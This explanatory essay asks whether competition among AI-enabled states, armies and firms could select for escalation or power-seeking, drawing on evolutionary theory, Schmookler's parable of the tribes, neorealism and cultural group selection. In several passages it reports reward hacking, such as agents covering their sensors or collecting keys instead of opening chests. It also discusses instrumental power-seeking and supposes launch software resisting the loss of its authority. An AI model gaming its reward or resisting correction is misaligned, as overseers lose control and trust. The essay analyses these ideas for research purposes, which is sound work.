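# Can competition among AI-enabled institutions produce goals nobody chose?

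## What does it mean for competition to produce a goal?

Competition among states, armies and companies changes which of them exist later. Some conquer their neighbours, some go bankrupt, and some survive by copying a more successful rival. If the winners share a way of behaving, that behaviour becomes more common, even if nobody decided that it should. Social scientists have long used this idea to explain why certain laws, business practices and forms of government spread. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether it also applies to AI-enabled institutions, meaning institutions in which AI systems make or carry out a large share of the decisions. They worry that competition could push such institutions towards escalation (raising the level of force or threat in a conflict) or power-seeking (gaining or keeping resources, influence or control beyond what an assigned task needs).

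The word "institution" has two uses. Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021), in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, reserve it for rules, such as those of marriage or property, and call a particular university or bank an organisation. The looser use, followed here, covers a body, such as a state, army or company, together with its lasting rules and roles. "Selection" means a change in a population because some variants survive or are copied more than others. It works by elimination when conquest, bankruptcy or closure removes the losers, and by imitation when survivors adopt the practices of the successful.

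### What selection needs

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population changes.

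Selection requires little beyond these conditions. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, and Lewontin expressly included culture. Resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Foresight is also unnecessary, since the faster strain takes over the flask without any bacterium intending it. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, though he added that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence for it.

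The 1970 wording requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, a flaw that matters when the entities are companies or armies. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer helps individuals reproduce. Lewontin's 1980 version requires only that the trait be heritable, so an aggressive company's successors must inherit its aggressiveness but not necessarily its profits.

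Godfrey-Smith also argues that variation need not be random. Selection can act on differences among military doctrines that general staffs have carefully designed, although it then explains less of the result. Culling without reproduction is a more doubtful case. If disease kills the weaker members of a population, the mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith regards this as only one part of evolution by natural selection. By the same reasoning, a war that destroys the cautious states in a region lowers the average level of caution once. For the shift to continue, the survivors' habits must pass to successors or imitators, and how far this happens in real organisations is a disputed question of fact.

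### Success without foresight

Twenty years before Lewontin's article, the economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms. Economists at the time disagreed about whether business people really do the calculations that textbooks attribute to them. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces Alchian's answer to his work at RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War, where the failure of early studies in military systems analysis persuaded him that uncertainty was a central problem for economics.

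Alchian (1950) pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that under uncertainty every action has a spread of possible outcomes, so nobody can pick the one that will earn the most. Firms that make a profit still stay in business, and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, and may be tempted to call the travellers on it wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed course.

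His example about wages is closer to real policy. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully tells an interviewer that the firm has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. A survey of employers' intentions would miss this change. An investigator who interviewed generals to explain a trend among armies would have the same problem.

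Alchian did not think firms really act at random. He held that foresight was sufficient for success but not necessary, and in his fuller model firms copy visible successes and experiment. Imitation plays the role of heredity, innovation that of mutation, and positive profit that of natural selection. A firm that copies badly may also innovate by stumbling on something better. Levallois recounts that when the economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological comparison, Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose copies inherit what they have learned among people, also notes that selection can favour behaviour nobody specified in advance.

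The argument has two limits. First, selection can act only on what somebody has tried, and success is relative, so the conduct that survives may still be poor. Alchian compared it to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Second, survival may be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the loser again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The survival of a company or an empire for a century is therefore weak evidence of anything unless we know how many started.

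### Three senses of "goal"

Claims that competition gives institutions "goals" run together at least three different things.

In one sense, a goal produced by competition is a tendency visible only in a population. For example, traffic out of Chicago may settle on one road even though no traveller aimed at that result. Calling such a tendency a "goal" is at best shorthand. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that treating something as an agent makes sense only if it has "unity of purpose", which organisms readily show and groups show less often. A population of rival armies is an especially poor candidate for agency because each army works against the others.

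An organisation's goal can also be a standing policy, such as a doctrine, a bonus scheme or a threshold for returning fire, that outlasts the people who introduced it. Currie and colleagues say that people learn such rules from one another and adjust them consciously or unconsciously. Some rules have no clear function, and others do lasting damage, as did the extractive arrangements that Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up in Latin America. People may also follow a rule without knowing what it achieves. *Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions* (Gavrilets and Currie, 2023) gives the example of Bali's irrigated rice fields, where rules tied to religious practice help determine when each field gets water. Simulations indicate that the timing also keeps down pests that would otherwise ruin the crop.

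In the remaining sense, a goal is an internal state of an AI system that represents some outcome and steers the system's actions towards it. People say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm whether or not it contains such a state. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for one in a language model that writes computer code. They gave the model tasks of two to four steps and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose combined output encodes the next step. A description decoded from these heads three tokens (word fragments) before the model began writing that step matched the step about 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the encoding into a program in a different programming language, the model carried out the same operation in up to 96% of cases, using different syntax.

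So the encoding comes before the action and causes it. The model keeps rebuilding the encoding from the instructions in the prompt as it works, rather than holding it steady. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the encoding counts as a goal if a goal need only be explicit content that causes behaviour, but not if it must be a single maintained state. Either way, the content is something like "check for palindromes", which a user had asked for, and is far from an ambition to control anything.

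Evidence for a goal in one of these senses is not evidence for a goal in another. Even with a single AI system, behaviour is an unreliable guide to internal goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. An observer who saw only the moves could infer that the model had a goal of collecting keys or that it was merely distracted by them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues add that a system may fail at a goal it has because it lacks the ability, and that a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

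If one model's behaviour does not settle what it represents internally, statistics about a hundred organisations settle it even less. A rising share of aggressive armies would show a tendency towards aggression, but every one of those armies could have acquired its doctrine by accident, and their software might represent nothing beyond the next target. Nor does an objective found inside a model establish a trend among organisations. Researchers might find that a model has an objective of gaining control while the organisations that use it are losing ground to everyone else.

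### Other routes to the same conduct

Suppose an army hands launch decisions to software, and its crises with neighbouring states then escalate faster. Selection is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others, and an investigator would expect to find different things under each.

The simplest alternative explanation is that people knowingly chose the goal under pressure. Commanders see that an enemy can strike within minutes, conclude that a human cannot respond in time, and delegate the decision to an AI system, perhaps with regret. If so, staff papers should record this reasoning, and armies that don't face a fast-moving enemy should not delegate. A treaty that both sides could verify might reverse the decision without anyone losing a war.

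On the selection account, the officers could have automated launch for almost any reason, including to save on salaries. The account depends on whether armies with automated launch win more often, or appear to, and whether other armies are defeated by them or copy them. If so, the share of such armies should rise even if no general staff ever understood why the arrangement works. It should stop rising if automated armies do no better than the rest, or if their successors drop the practice. Testing this requires observing a population of armies over time, not just one army's history.

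Choice and selection overlap because somebody has to decide to imitate, so it is useful to ask whether the imitator chose the consequence. An army might buy a victorious rival's entire command system for its logistics and also get a low launch threshold. The threshold would then be a correlated trait, one that spreads only because it is linked to something else that gives an advantage.

A badly specified training objective would leave different evidence. Developers often reward an AI system for something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Launch software that gained points for interceptions and lost none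 for false alarms could learn to launch too readily in much the same way. That fault should appear on a test range, and even in an army with no enemies. It should also appear among the supplier's other customers, and retraining against a better measure should reduce it.

Training can be described as selection, so it is easy to confuse with selection among institutions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does, and training as a process that strengthens the patterns whose behaviour earned reward. When the reward is flawed, the motivations the developer intended are generally not the ones training favours most. The process resembles natural selection, but the variants compete inside one model and the developer's scoring decides between them. Training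 and selection among institutions can also favour opposite traits. For example, training may produce a cautious launch system, and war may then eliminate the armies that bought it.

Finally, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains instrumental convergence as the idea that certain goals help with a very wide range of further goals, so one can predict that a capable agent will pursue them without knowing its ultimate aims. Staying in operation is one such goal. Launch software that was a capable agent would resist losing its authority whether its final aim was to defend a border or to cut costs. This resistance should appear in systems with different owners and different training, depend on the ability to plan ahead, and occur even without a rival army. Instrumental convergence does not by itself predict that the software would launch early.

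Researchers dispute how much the idea predicts. Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim but proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, which limits what we can predict. We can predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Selection among institutions does not depend on who is right, because organisations that accumulate power may last longer even if no person or program in them has reasoned that power is useful.

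### How fast a small advantage spreads

Take 100 organisations, of which 5 are aggressive. In each round the aggressive ones leave, on average, 10% more successors than the others, and every successor behaves like its parent. The odds of picking an aggressive organisation start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round:

odds after *t* rounds = (1/19) × 1.1^*t*

Half the population is aggressive when the odds reach 1. This requires 1.1^*t* = 19, so *t* = ln 19 / ln 1.1, or about 31 rounds. The early change is easy to overlook. The aggressive share is 12% after 10 rounds, 26% after 20, and 95% by round 62.

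The speed of the takeover depends heavily on the size of the advantage. At 1%, the 5 aggressive organisations would need nearly 300 rounds to reach half of the population. Lewontin cites a case among evening primroses in which one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, an advantage that would make the aggressive organisations a majority in three rounds.

The length of a round matters just as much. If a round takes 25 years, roughly the time in which one generation of officers or officials replaces another, 31 rounds take nearly 800 years. If a round takes three months, because organisations run on software that they can replace or copy every quarter, 31 rounds take under 8 years. Speed can also be the only advantage one type has over another. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one faster than the other. If one splits every day and the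 other every second day, each individual leaves exactly two offspring, but after ten days one founder of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slower type has 32.

The calculation rests on assumptions that can fail. If one in eleven successors of aggressive organisations turned out restrained, the 10% advantage would be gone, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If only 5 organisations were aggressive at the start, a few early accidents could eliminate them however large their advantage, which biologists call drift. The advantage may also change as the proportion of aggressive organisations changes, which Lewontin thought common and perhaps even the rule. For example, an aggressive army that prospers among cautious neighbours may do badly once most of its neighbours are aggressive too. The aggressive share would then level off, possibly well below half.

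## How could war spread institutions that nobody wanted?

It is easy to assume in a calculation that aggressive organisations grow faster, but in reality that advantage needs a cause. War is an obvious candidate, and the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler based a theory of history on it in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He wanted to know why ten thousand years of civilisation had done so little for most of the people living in it.

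### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler first questions an explanation that he thinks most people hold without stating it, which he calls selection by human choice. On this view, people try things, keep what serves them and drop the rest. Cuisines develop this way, as cooks learn which plants are poisonous, which taste good and how their neighbours use nuts and herbs. If civilisation had developed like a cuisine, life should have got steadily better, but Schmookler doubts that it did. According to the anthropologists he relies on, hunter-gatherers had plenty of leisure and little coercion, whereas slaves built the great monuments of the ancient world. People did sometimes choose badly, as when farmers irrigated dry land and eventually ruined it with salt, but he thinks our ancestors were too resourceful for such mistakes to explain so much.

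Schmookler's own explanation starts with several tribes living within reach of one another and no authority above them. They can live in peace only if all of them choose it, because a single tribe can force all the others to prepare for war. Suppose one tribe wants to expand. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and settles the land. It conquers another and reorganises it to serve the conquerors. A third tribe flees to somewhere remote and poor, and the aggressor occupies the land it left. A fourth defends itself, which requires adopting whatever made the aggressor strong. Schmookler calls these outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation, and argues that all four spread "the ways of power".

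Schmookler defines power as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another. The "ways" of power include weapons, but also forms of government, economies, beliefs and habits of mind, so the process could reshape most of a society. He dates its beginning to the spread of farming. Bands of hunter-gatherers were too alike for selection among them to matter much. Farming let societies grow and become very different from one another, and growth brought them into conflict. Schmookler credits earlier writers, including the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, with parts of the idea, but says nobody had developed it.

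People still make choices in this process, but Schmookler compares them to a man with a gun at his back who may choose between his money and his life. The man wants to keep both, but he doesn't have that option. Schmookler thinks even conquerors are less free than they look, because competition between societies determines which kinds of rulers shape history.

An institution that spreads in this way may still be good for the people who live under it. Schmookler describes the process as indifferent to human welfare, not hostile to it. Competition can favour decent food supplies and public order, because hungry soldiers and disorderly societies fight badly. But these benefits are secure only while they contribute to power. He compares the citizens of a prosperous state to dairy cows, whose owner feeds them well until they are worth more as meat.

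He also limited the thesis. Selection is slow, and weak societies may survive beside strong ones for centuries. Some things spread because people want them, and he gave antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty as examples. A world of powerful societies could also contain few people who care much about power. When coal dust darkened Britain, predators ate more of the pale moths and the dark ones multiplied, but being dark did not become the moths' goal.

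Schmookler himself weakens the comparison with moths. People, unlike moths, can see what is happening to them and arm on purpose, so an arms race mixes selection with deliberate choice under pressure. He also expects selection eventually to favour societies whose desire for power exceeds any material need, and those societies would be pursuing power as a goal. More damagingly, he concedes that the evidence does not prove that selection for power caused the major changes in human society. Those changes have made societies more powerful, as the theory predicts, but many of them also help people do things other than compete.

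A Los Angeles Times notice of the book's paperback edition (1986) described its subject as the "grimly inevitable" spread of power. Esquire's reviewer, as quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, found the book troubling and difficult but "in the end, hopeful". Both descriptions fit, because Schmookler blames the process on the lack of any order above societies, not on human nature, and so he thinks people could end it by creating such an order.

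### War as an invention

Schmookler traces the first aggression to population pressure, which drove growing societies to take their neighbours' land. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had earlier argued instead, in *Warfare is Only an Invention* (1940), that war is an invention, like writing or trial by jury, and that people who have never thought of it don't do it. Fights, wife-stealing and murders were common among the Inuit, whom she called Eskimo, but groups never organised to fight other groups, so an aggressive temperament is not enough to produce war. War doesn't depend on states or social classes either, since the Andaman Islanders, who hunted and gathered in tiny bands, fought open battles with armies of perhaps fifteen.

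The Pueblo Indians are Mead's most useful case for testing the parable. They were a mild people who fought only in defence, but they had to think about war because their neighbours raided them. She doubted that persuasion alone could make people give up an invention. They would have to recognise its defects and find a replacement, as they did when trial by jury replaced trial by combat.

Scientific American's *Margaret Mead's war theory kicks butt of neo-Darwinian and Malthusian models* notes that Mead did not directly explain why war, a risky invention, spread so far, but that later anthropologists did. Clayton and Carole Robarchek called war "contagious" because once one group takes it up, its neighbours must do the same or perish. Lawrence Keeley found that in North America, a few extremely warlike tribes had often provoked the wars across their whole region.

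The Robarcheks' fieldwork with the Semai of Malaysia and the Waorani of Ecuador is also evidence against population pressure as the cause of war. The Semai population is 60 times denser and has much less food, yet the Semai are among the most peaceful people known, while war has killed as much as 60% of the Waorani. Analyses of more than 300 societies have found no clear link between war and chronic scarcity either. The parable can still hold, since it requires only one aggressor, whatever the motive.

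The essayist Barbara Ehrenreich, writing in The Progressive, compared war to an epidemic. Groups take it up in response to warlike neighbours, and losses in one war provoke wars of revenge. In her account, the First World War drew in most of Europe and reproduced itself two decades later as the Second. A society that fights must train, arm and feed its fighters, and it changes to do so, though not always in the same direction. Ehrenreich cites the historian Victor Davis Hanson, who argued that the ancient Greek phalanx, in which soldiers depended on one another as equals, helped democracy to emerge among free men. The mass armies of seventeenth-century Europe required large bureaucracies to collect taxes.

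In the parable, whatever spreads makes its owner stronger. Ehrenreich calls war a parasite, which can spread while weakening its hosts. Her examples are North Korea, where people starved while the state developed nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which she thinks militarism helped bring down. This difference could be tested. If military institutions spread because they strengthen their owners, the best-armed societies should last longest. If they spread mainly through fear, every society in a region could arm and all could end up poorer, even without any conquest.

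### Why states grow alike

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz founded neorealism, which explains how states behave mainly by the absence of any government above them. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives two reasons why states grow alike. Through competition, states that manage their power badly lose ground or disappear, while others copy those that do well. Through socialisation, states that regularly deal with one another come to follow the same conventions. The Bolsheviks, for example, came to power scorning ordinary diplomacy, but within a few years they behaved much like other governments at conferences.

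Waltz did not assume that leaders calculate well. *Reckless States and Realism* (John Mearsheimer, 2009) quotes him telling a conference in his honour, "I don't like the word rationality". Mearsheimer reads Waltz as assuming that states often ignore the balance of power and suffer for it, which makes Waltz's argument similar to Alchian's about firms.

Waltz and Schmookler rely on a similar mechanism but expect it to favour different conduct. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) treats power as a useful means that a state can have too little or too much of. A weak state invites attack, while a very strong one frightens other states into arming and combining against it. If he is right, states that stop seeking power once they have enough should do better than states that always want more.

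Elimination is also a weak force among modern states. Waltz himself observed in 1979 that few states die, and said he would bet on a list of them to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. The list included the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991 without being conquered. If modern states have grown more alike, copying must explain much of the similarity, so it matters what they copy.

### Do all four outcomes spread power?

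How far "power" has spread through war depends on whether we count land, societies, weapons or aims. Suppose ten tribes hold one valley each, and one of them is expansionist. It wipes out one neighbour and settles the valley, absorbs a second, and occupies the valley of a third, which has fled over the mountains. A fourth neighbour arms itself. The expansionists now hold four of the ten valleys. Eight independent tribes remain, including the one that fled. Two of the eight are armed for war, but only one wants to expand, compared with one in ten at the start.

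Withdrawal is the weakest of Schmookler's four cases, because the refugees keep their way of life and lose only their land. Schmookler answers that escape "can only buy time", because transport improves, populations rise and rulers look for more people to rule. The British Empire, for example, eventually reached the peoples of remote Australia. But this argument depends on a later encounter, which would have to end in one of the other outcomes. Until then, a peaceful alternative survives, and if the expansion stops first, the encounter may never happen.

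Destroying a society spreads the conquerors' institutions only if they put something in its place. When the Mongols took Peking in 1215, they massacred the inhabitants and burned the city. According to the historian René Grousset, they did this largely because they had no idea what else to do with it.

A conquered society can even absorb its conquerors. To govern China, the Mongols had to adopt Chinese methods of administration, and they came to resemble the people they ruled. One of Schmookler's two replies, which historians can test, is that conquerors change a society most when the gap in power between them is widest. Rome left a deeper mark on France and Spain than on the Middle East, which already had organisation and technology comparable to Rome's.

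His other reply is that ultimate victory means controlling the peace, and that the Mongols had no better system to impose. This makes the theory nearly impossible to disprove. If the Mongols' victory shows the power of mounted archers, and their assimilation shows the power of Chinese bureaucracy, then whichever institution survives will count as a way of power. A fair test would require specifying beforehand which institutions add to power.

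Imitation raises a harder problem, because a threatened tribe needs to match the aggressor's strength but does not obviously need to adopt its goals. In Mead's account, the Pueblo used easily defended villages on mesas and did not become raiders. Schmookler cites Japan as a country that industrialised in the nineteenth century to avoid being colonised like its neighbours, but Japan went on to colonise Taiwan and Korea.

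New weapons can change a society's aims. An army creates officers and officials whose careers depend on it, and Schmookler thinks that ruling elites come to value domination for its own sake. Fear can make a society behave the same way without changing its values. The political scientist Azar Gat, quoted in Scientific American, argues that societies in a violent region have a strong incentive to strike first, which makes their neighbours less secure.

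Whether war spreads aggression depends largely on whether societies can defend themselves without also gaining the ability to attack. A village on a mesa can, because its position protects it without helping it invade anyone. Where the only effective defence is an army that could also invade, neighbours have more to fear and the society has more opportunity to attack. Aggression could then spread along with military strength, because the two are correlated.

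Schmookler's four outcomes do not include an alliance. Suppose each of nine peaceful tribes has a strength of 1, the aggressor has a strength of 3, and the strengths of allies add up. The aggressor can beat any one or two neighbours, but it loses to any four that fight together. If the neighbours combine in time, selection works against aggression. They cannot wait long, because each conquest adds 1 to the aggressor's strength and removes a possible ally. After three conquests, the aggressor has a strength of 6, equal to that of the six remaining tribes combined, and from then on no alliance can be stronger than the aggressor. Each tribe also has a reason to let the others do the fighting.

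Waltz thought that states often overcome these difficulties. He argued in his 1979 book that secondary states, when free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. A stronger side's brutality gives them a further reason to resist. Schmookler himself quotes Machiavelli's opinion that Florence would have ruled all Tuscany if it had treated its neighbours gently, and observes that Hitler's reliance on coercion provoked resistance all over Europe.

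An aggressor's methods may survive even when an alliance defeats the aggressor. Coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler, but Schmookler argues that the two men pushed their opponents towards total war, in which a state harnesses its whole society for fighting. The means of conquest can therefore spread even as the ambition to conquer becomes rarer.

More than thirty years after the book came out, a reader objected that Schmookler exaggerated when he wrote that "no order" regulated how societies interacted, since European states had long had a system of treaties. Schmookler (2017), in *Better Human Story # 5*, replied that he had been describing the beginnings of civilisation, and agreed that treaties, international law and the United Nations now provide some order. But he thought this order could not restrain the most powerful states, and gave as examples China in Tibet, Russia in Chechnya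 and the United States in Iraq.

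## When can selection act on whole groups?

Schmookler treated each tribe as a unit that grows stronger or weaker as a whole. But war also gives the members of a tribe conflicting interests. The men who fight may die, while those who stay at home share the land that the fighters win. If the men who stay at home prosper and the young copy them, willingness to fight should decline inside every tribe, even the victorious ones. Group selection, in which whole groups succeed or fail because of traits their members share, can spread a trait that harms the individuals who have it only if it outweighs this decline within groups.

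### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation that separates the two effects. For a population divided into groups, it reads:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*W*, *z*) / mean *W* + E(*W* × change in *z*) / mean *W*

Here *z* is the share of a group's members who have the trait, in this case contributing to the war effort, and *W* is the factor by which the group grows in one round. Cov(*W*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more contributors grow faster. It is calculated by multiplying each group's difference from the average *W* by its difference from the average *z*, then averaging the products. E stands for an average over the groups, and "change in *z*" is the rise or fall in a group's own share of contributors during the round. This change is multiplied by *W* because it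 matters more in a group that has grown. Dividing by mean *W* removes the effect of overall population growth. All the averages weight groups by their starting size. The covariance term measures the effect of competition between groups, and the E term measures the effect of changes within them.

Suppose two groups are equal in size, one with 80% contributors and the other with 20%. During the round, the share of contributors in each group falls by 2 percentage points because some die or learn to shirk. The first group grows to 1.2 times its size and the second shrinks to 0.8 times, so mean *W* is 1. The first group is 0.2 above average in growth and 0.3 above average in contributors, and the second is equally far below on both, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The E term is −0.02, so the overall share of contributors rises by 0.04, from 50% to 54%. The overall share rises even though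 the share in each group falls, because the group with more contributors now makes up 60% of the population.

If the groups instead start at 52% and 48% and everything else stays the same, the covariance drops to 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, the internal loss is still 0.02, and the overall share falls to 48.4%. At these growth rates, the groups would have to start at 60% and 40% for the overall share to stay level. The example even understates the fall, because two groups so alike would hardly grow at such different rates. If growth depended on contributors as steeply as in the first example, the growth factors would be about 1.013 and 0.987, and competition between the groups would offset almost none of the internal loss.

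The gain in the first example is also temporary. If the same growth rates and losses continue, the overall share of contributors peaks at about 63% after six rounds. By then the faster-growing group makes up 92% of the population, so its further growth relative to the rest can no longer offset the falling share of contributors within it. By round 15 contributors are a minority again. Group selection on a costly trait needs large differences between groups and something that either renews those differences or stops the losses within groups.

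### Why biologists rejected early group selection

Until the 1960s, many biologists explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species without checking whether these conditions held. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby gives examples in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism* (2012). The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards thought that animals sacrificed some of their own reproduction so that their local group would not outgrow its food supply. Konrad Lorenz thought that weaker animals gave way to stronger ones for the good of all. The anthropologist Marvin Harris described warfare as a form of population control that had evolved through selection among groups.

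George Williams replied in 1966 that animals that bred freely would leave more offspring than their restrained neighbours, so restraint should disappear from within the group. John Maynard Smith had already modelled the problem in 1964 with imaginary mice living in haystacks, and found that self-sacrifice could survive only if the groups seldom mixed. Real animals do mix, and as migrants carry genes between neighbouring groups, the groups become alike.

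Researchers measure how much groups differ with a statistic called F_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if members of a group never differ from one another but the groups do. In the two examples above it is 0.36 and 0.0016. Rearranging the Price equation shows that a costly trait spreads only if

benefit / cost > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

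where the benefit is how much faster a group grows if everyone contributes than if nobody does, and the cost is how far a contributor falls behind the shirkers in the same group. At an F_ST of 0.002, the largest genetic value that geneticists found among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Congo, the benefit must be about 500 times the cost. At 0.2 it need only be four times the cost.

### Why culture might be different

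Learned norms may keep groups much more different from one another than genes can. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give two main reasons, conformity and punishment. People tend to copy what most of those around them do, so migrants soon drop their old habits, though they keep their genes. Groups also punish members who break the rules. This reduces the disadvantage of contributing relative to shirking, and so weakens the selection against contributors within groups that defeats group selection in the Price equation.

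Punishment can sustain almost any norm if it burdens the punisher little and the offender a lot. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran an experiment in 16 societies in which players chose how much to give to a common fund and could then penalise one another. Where players penalised those who gave little, contributions rose to a high level. In some societies they penalised generous players too, and contributions stayed low. Neighbouring groups can therefore settle into quite different norms, some of them harmful, and selection between groups can act on those differences.

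Defeat also affects culture and genes differently. When a beaten group scatters, the survivors carry their genes into the groups that take them in, which makes those groups more alike genetically. But refugees who have to fit in give up their old norms, so a culture can die out even if most of its members live. Group selection on learned norms and institutions, called cultural group selection, can work through this kind of elimination. It can also work when groups imitate successful ones, or when people leave a badly run society for a better one and adopt its ways.

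Selection among groups can work indirectly, as it did when the Nuer, cattle herders of southern Sudan, rapidly took over land from the neighbouring Dinka in the nineteenth century. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich cite the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced this success to Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes for a bride. These customs supported larger tribes, which could send more men to fight, and many defeated Dinka became Nuer. Marriage customs could thus spread through war without anyone having designed them for that purpose.

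### Clans in New Guinea

The theory works only if groups disappear often enough. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records of violent conflict in New Guinea to estimate how many groups broke up in each generation. Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives their rates for clans as 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, whose wars killed about 35% of the men, 18% of clans disappeared every 25 years. Another review, *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cites the 1995 study for a lower figure of 10% every 25 years. If the median of 16.7% held for a century, about half of all clans would disappear.

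Soltis and colleagues estimated from such rates that a cultural trait benefiting its group could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. That is fast enough to matter for the growth of states over several millennia, but far too slow to explain a change in military doctrine within one lifetime. As in the theory, most people in a defeated clan survived and joined other clans.

The study established that groups disappeared but gave little evidence of why. Richerson and colleagues, including two of the study's three authors, concede that the New Guinea records held little information about which cultural traits selection might have favoured. If clans fell because of bad luck or a poor position, the survivors' culture would be no better suited to war than the losers'.

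Turchin, who also simulates how war created large states, raises a further problem. Clans that fight in New Guinea usually belong to the same language group, so they share much of their culture. Language groups rarely disappear, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. War there is therefore most intense between the groups that are most similar culturally. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest, which keep the fighting local, and contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a few peoples repeatedly spread over thousands of kilometres.

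### Herders in Kenya

A more direct test compares how much groups differ with how willing their members are to help one another. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) studied four herding peoples of northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They compete for pasture and water, and their young men raid other peoples for cattle. If competition between cultures shaped their norms, people should feel most obliged to help strangers who share their culture.

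The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as raiding, punishment and family life, and calculated F_ST from the answers. All but four participants also judged 16 short stories in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger, who came from the participant's own clan, another clan in the same ethnic group, or another ethnic group. Some Turkana participants heard about a stranger from their own or another grazing territory.

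Clans and territories within one people differed little, with F_ST between 0.002 and 0.058, while F_ST between peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. By the condition above, a costly norm that helped a whole people would need a benefit roughly 4 to 10 times its cost, whereas one that helped only a clan would need at least 16 times. People's sense of obligation followed the same pattern, with the predicted chance that someone would endorse the helpful act nearly halving as F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

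Distance could explain part of this, because people who live far apart differ more and also know each other less. F_ST and distance were correlated at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, even though they were the least correlated with distance (0.63). The data also contain less independent variation than the number of participants suggests, because nearly everyone who heard about a stranger from another people was assigned the same averaged F_ST. The result therefore largely compares help within a people with help across its borders.

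The anthropologists Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson had earlier raised a wider doubt about F_ST. Culture often changes gradually across a landscape, and sampling only a few places can make it look like a set of separate groups. There would then be fewer distinct groups for competition to act on. Sharp borders of language and loyalty make this less of a worry in Kenya than in many places, but the study measured norms at only one moment and did not track whether they caused any group to win or lose.

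Research on Turkana cattle raiding bears directly on goals that nobody chose. In one area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms still encourage raids on other peoples, though they forbid stealing cattle from almost a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew think competition between groups explains why such norms persist when most people would gain from a wider peace.

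The Rendille are an exception. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. They were more willing to endorse helping a Samburu than helping someone from another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have discussed and agreed on this policy, so at least one norm about war and peace was probably chosen deliberately.

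### Is it really group selection?

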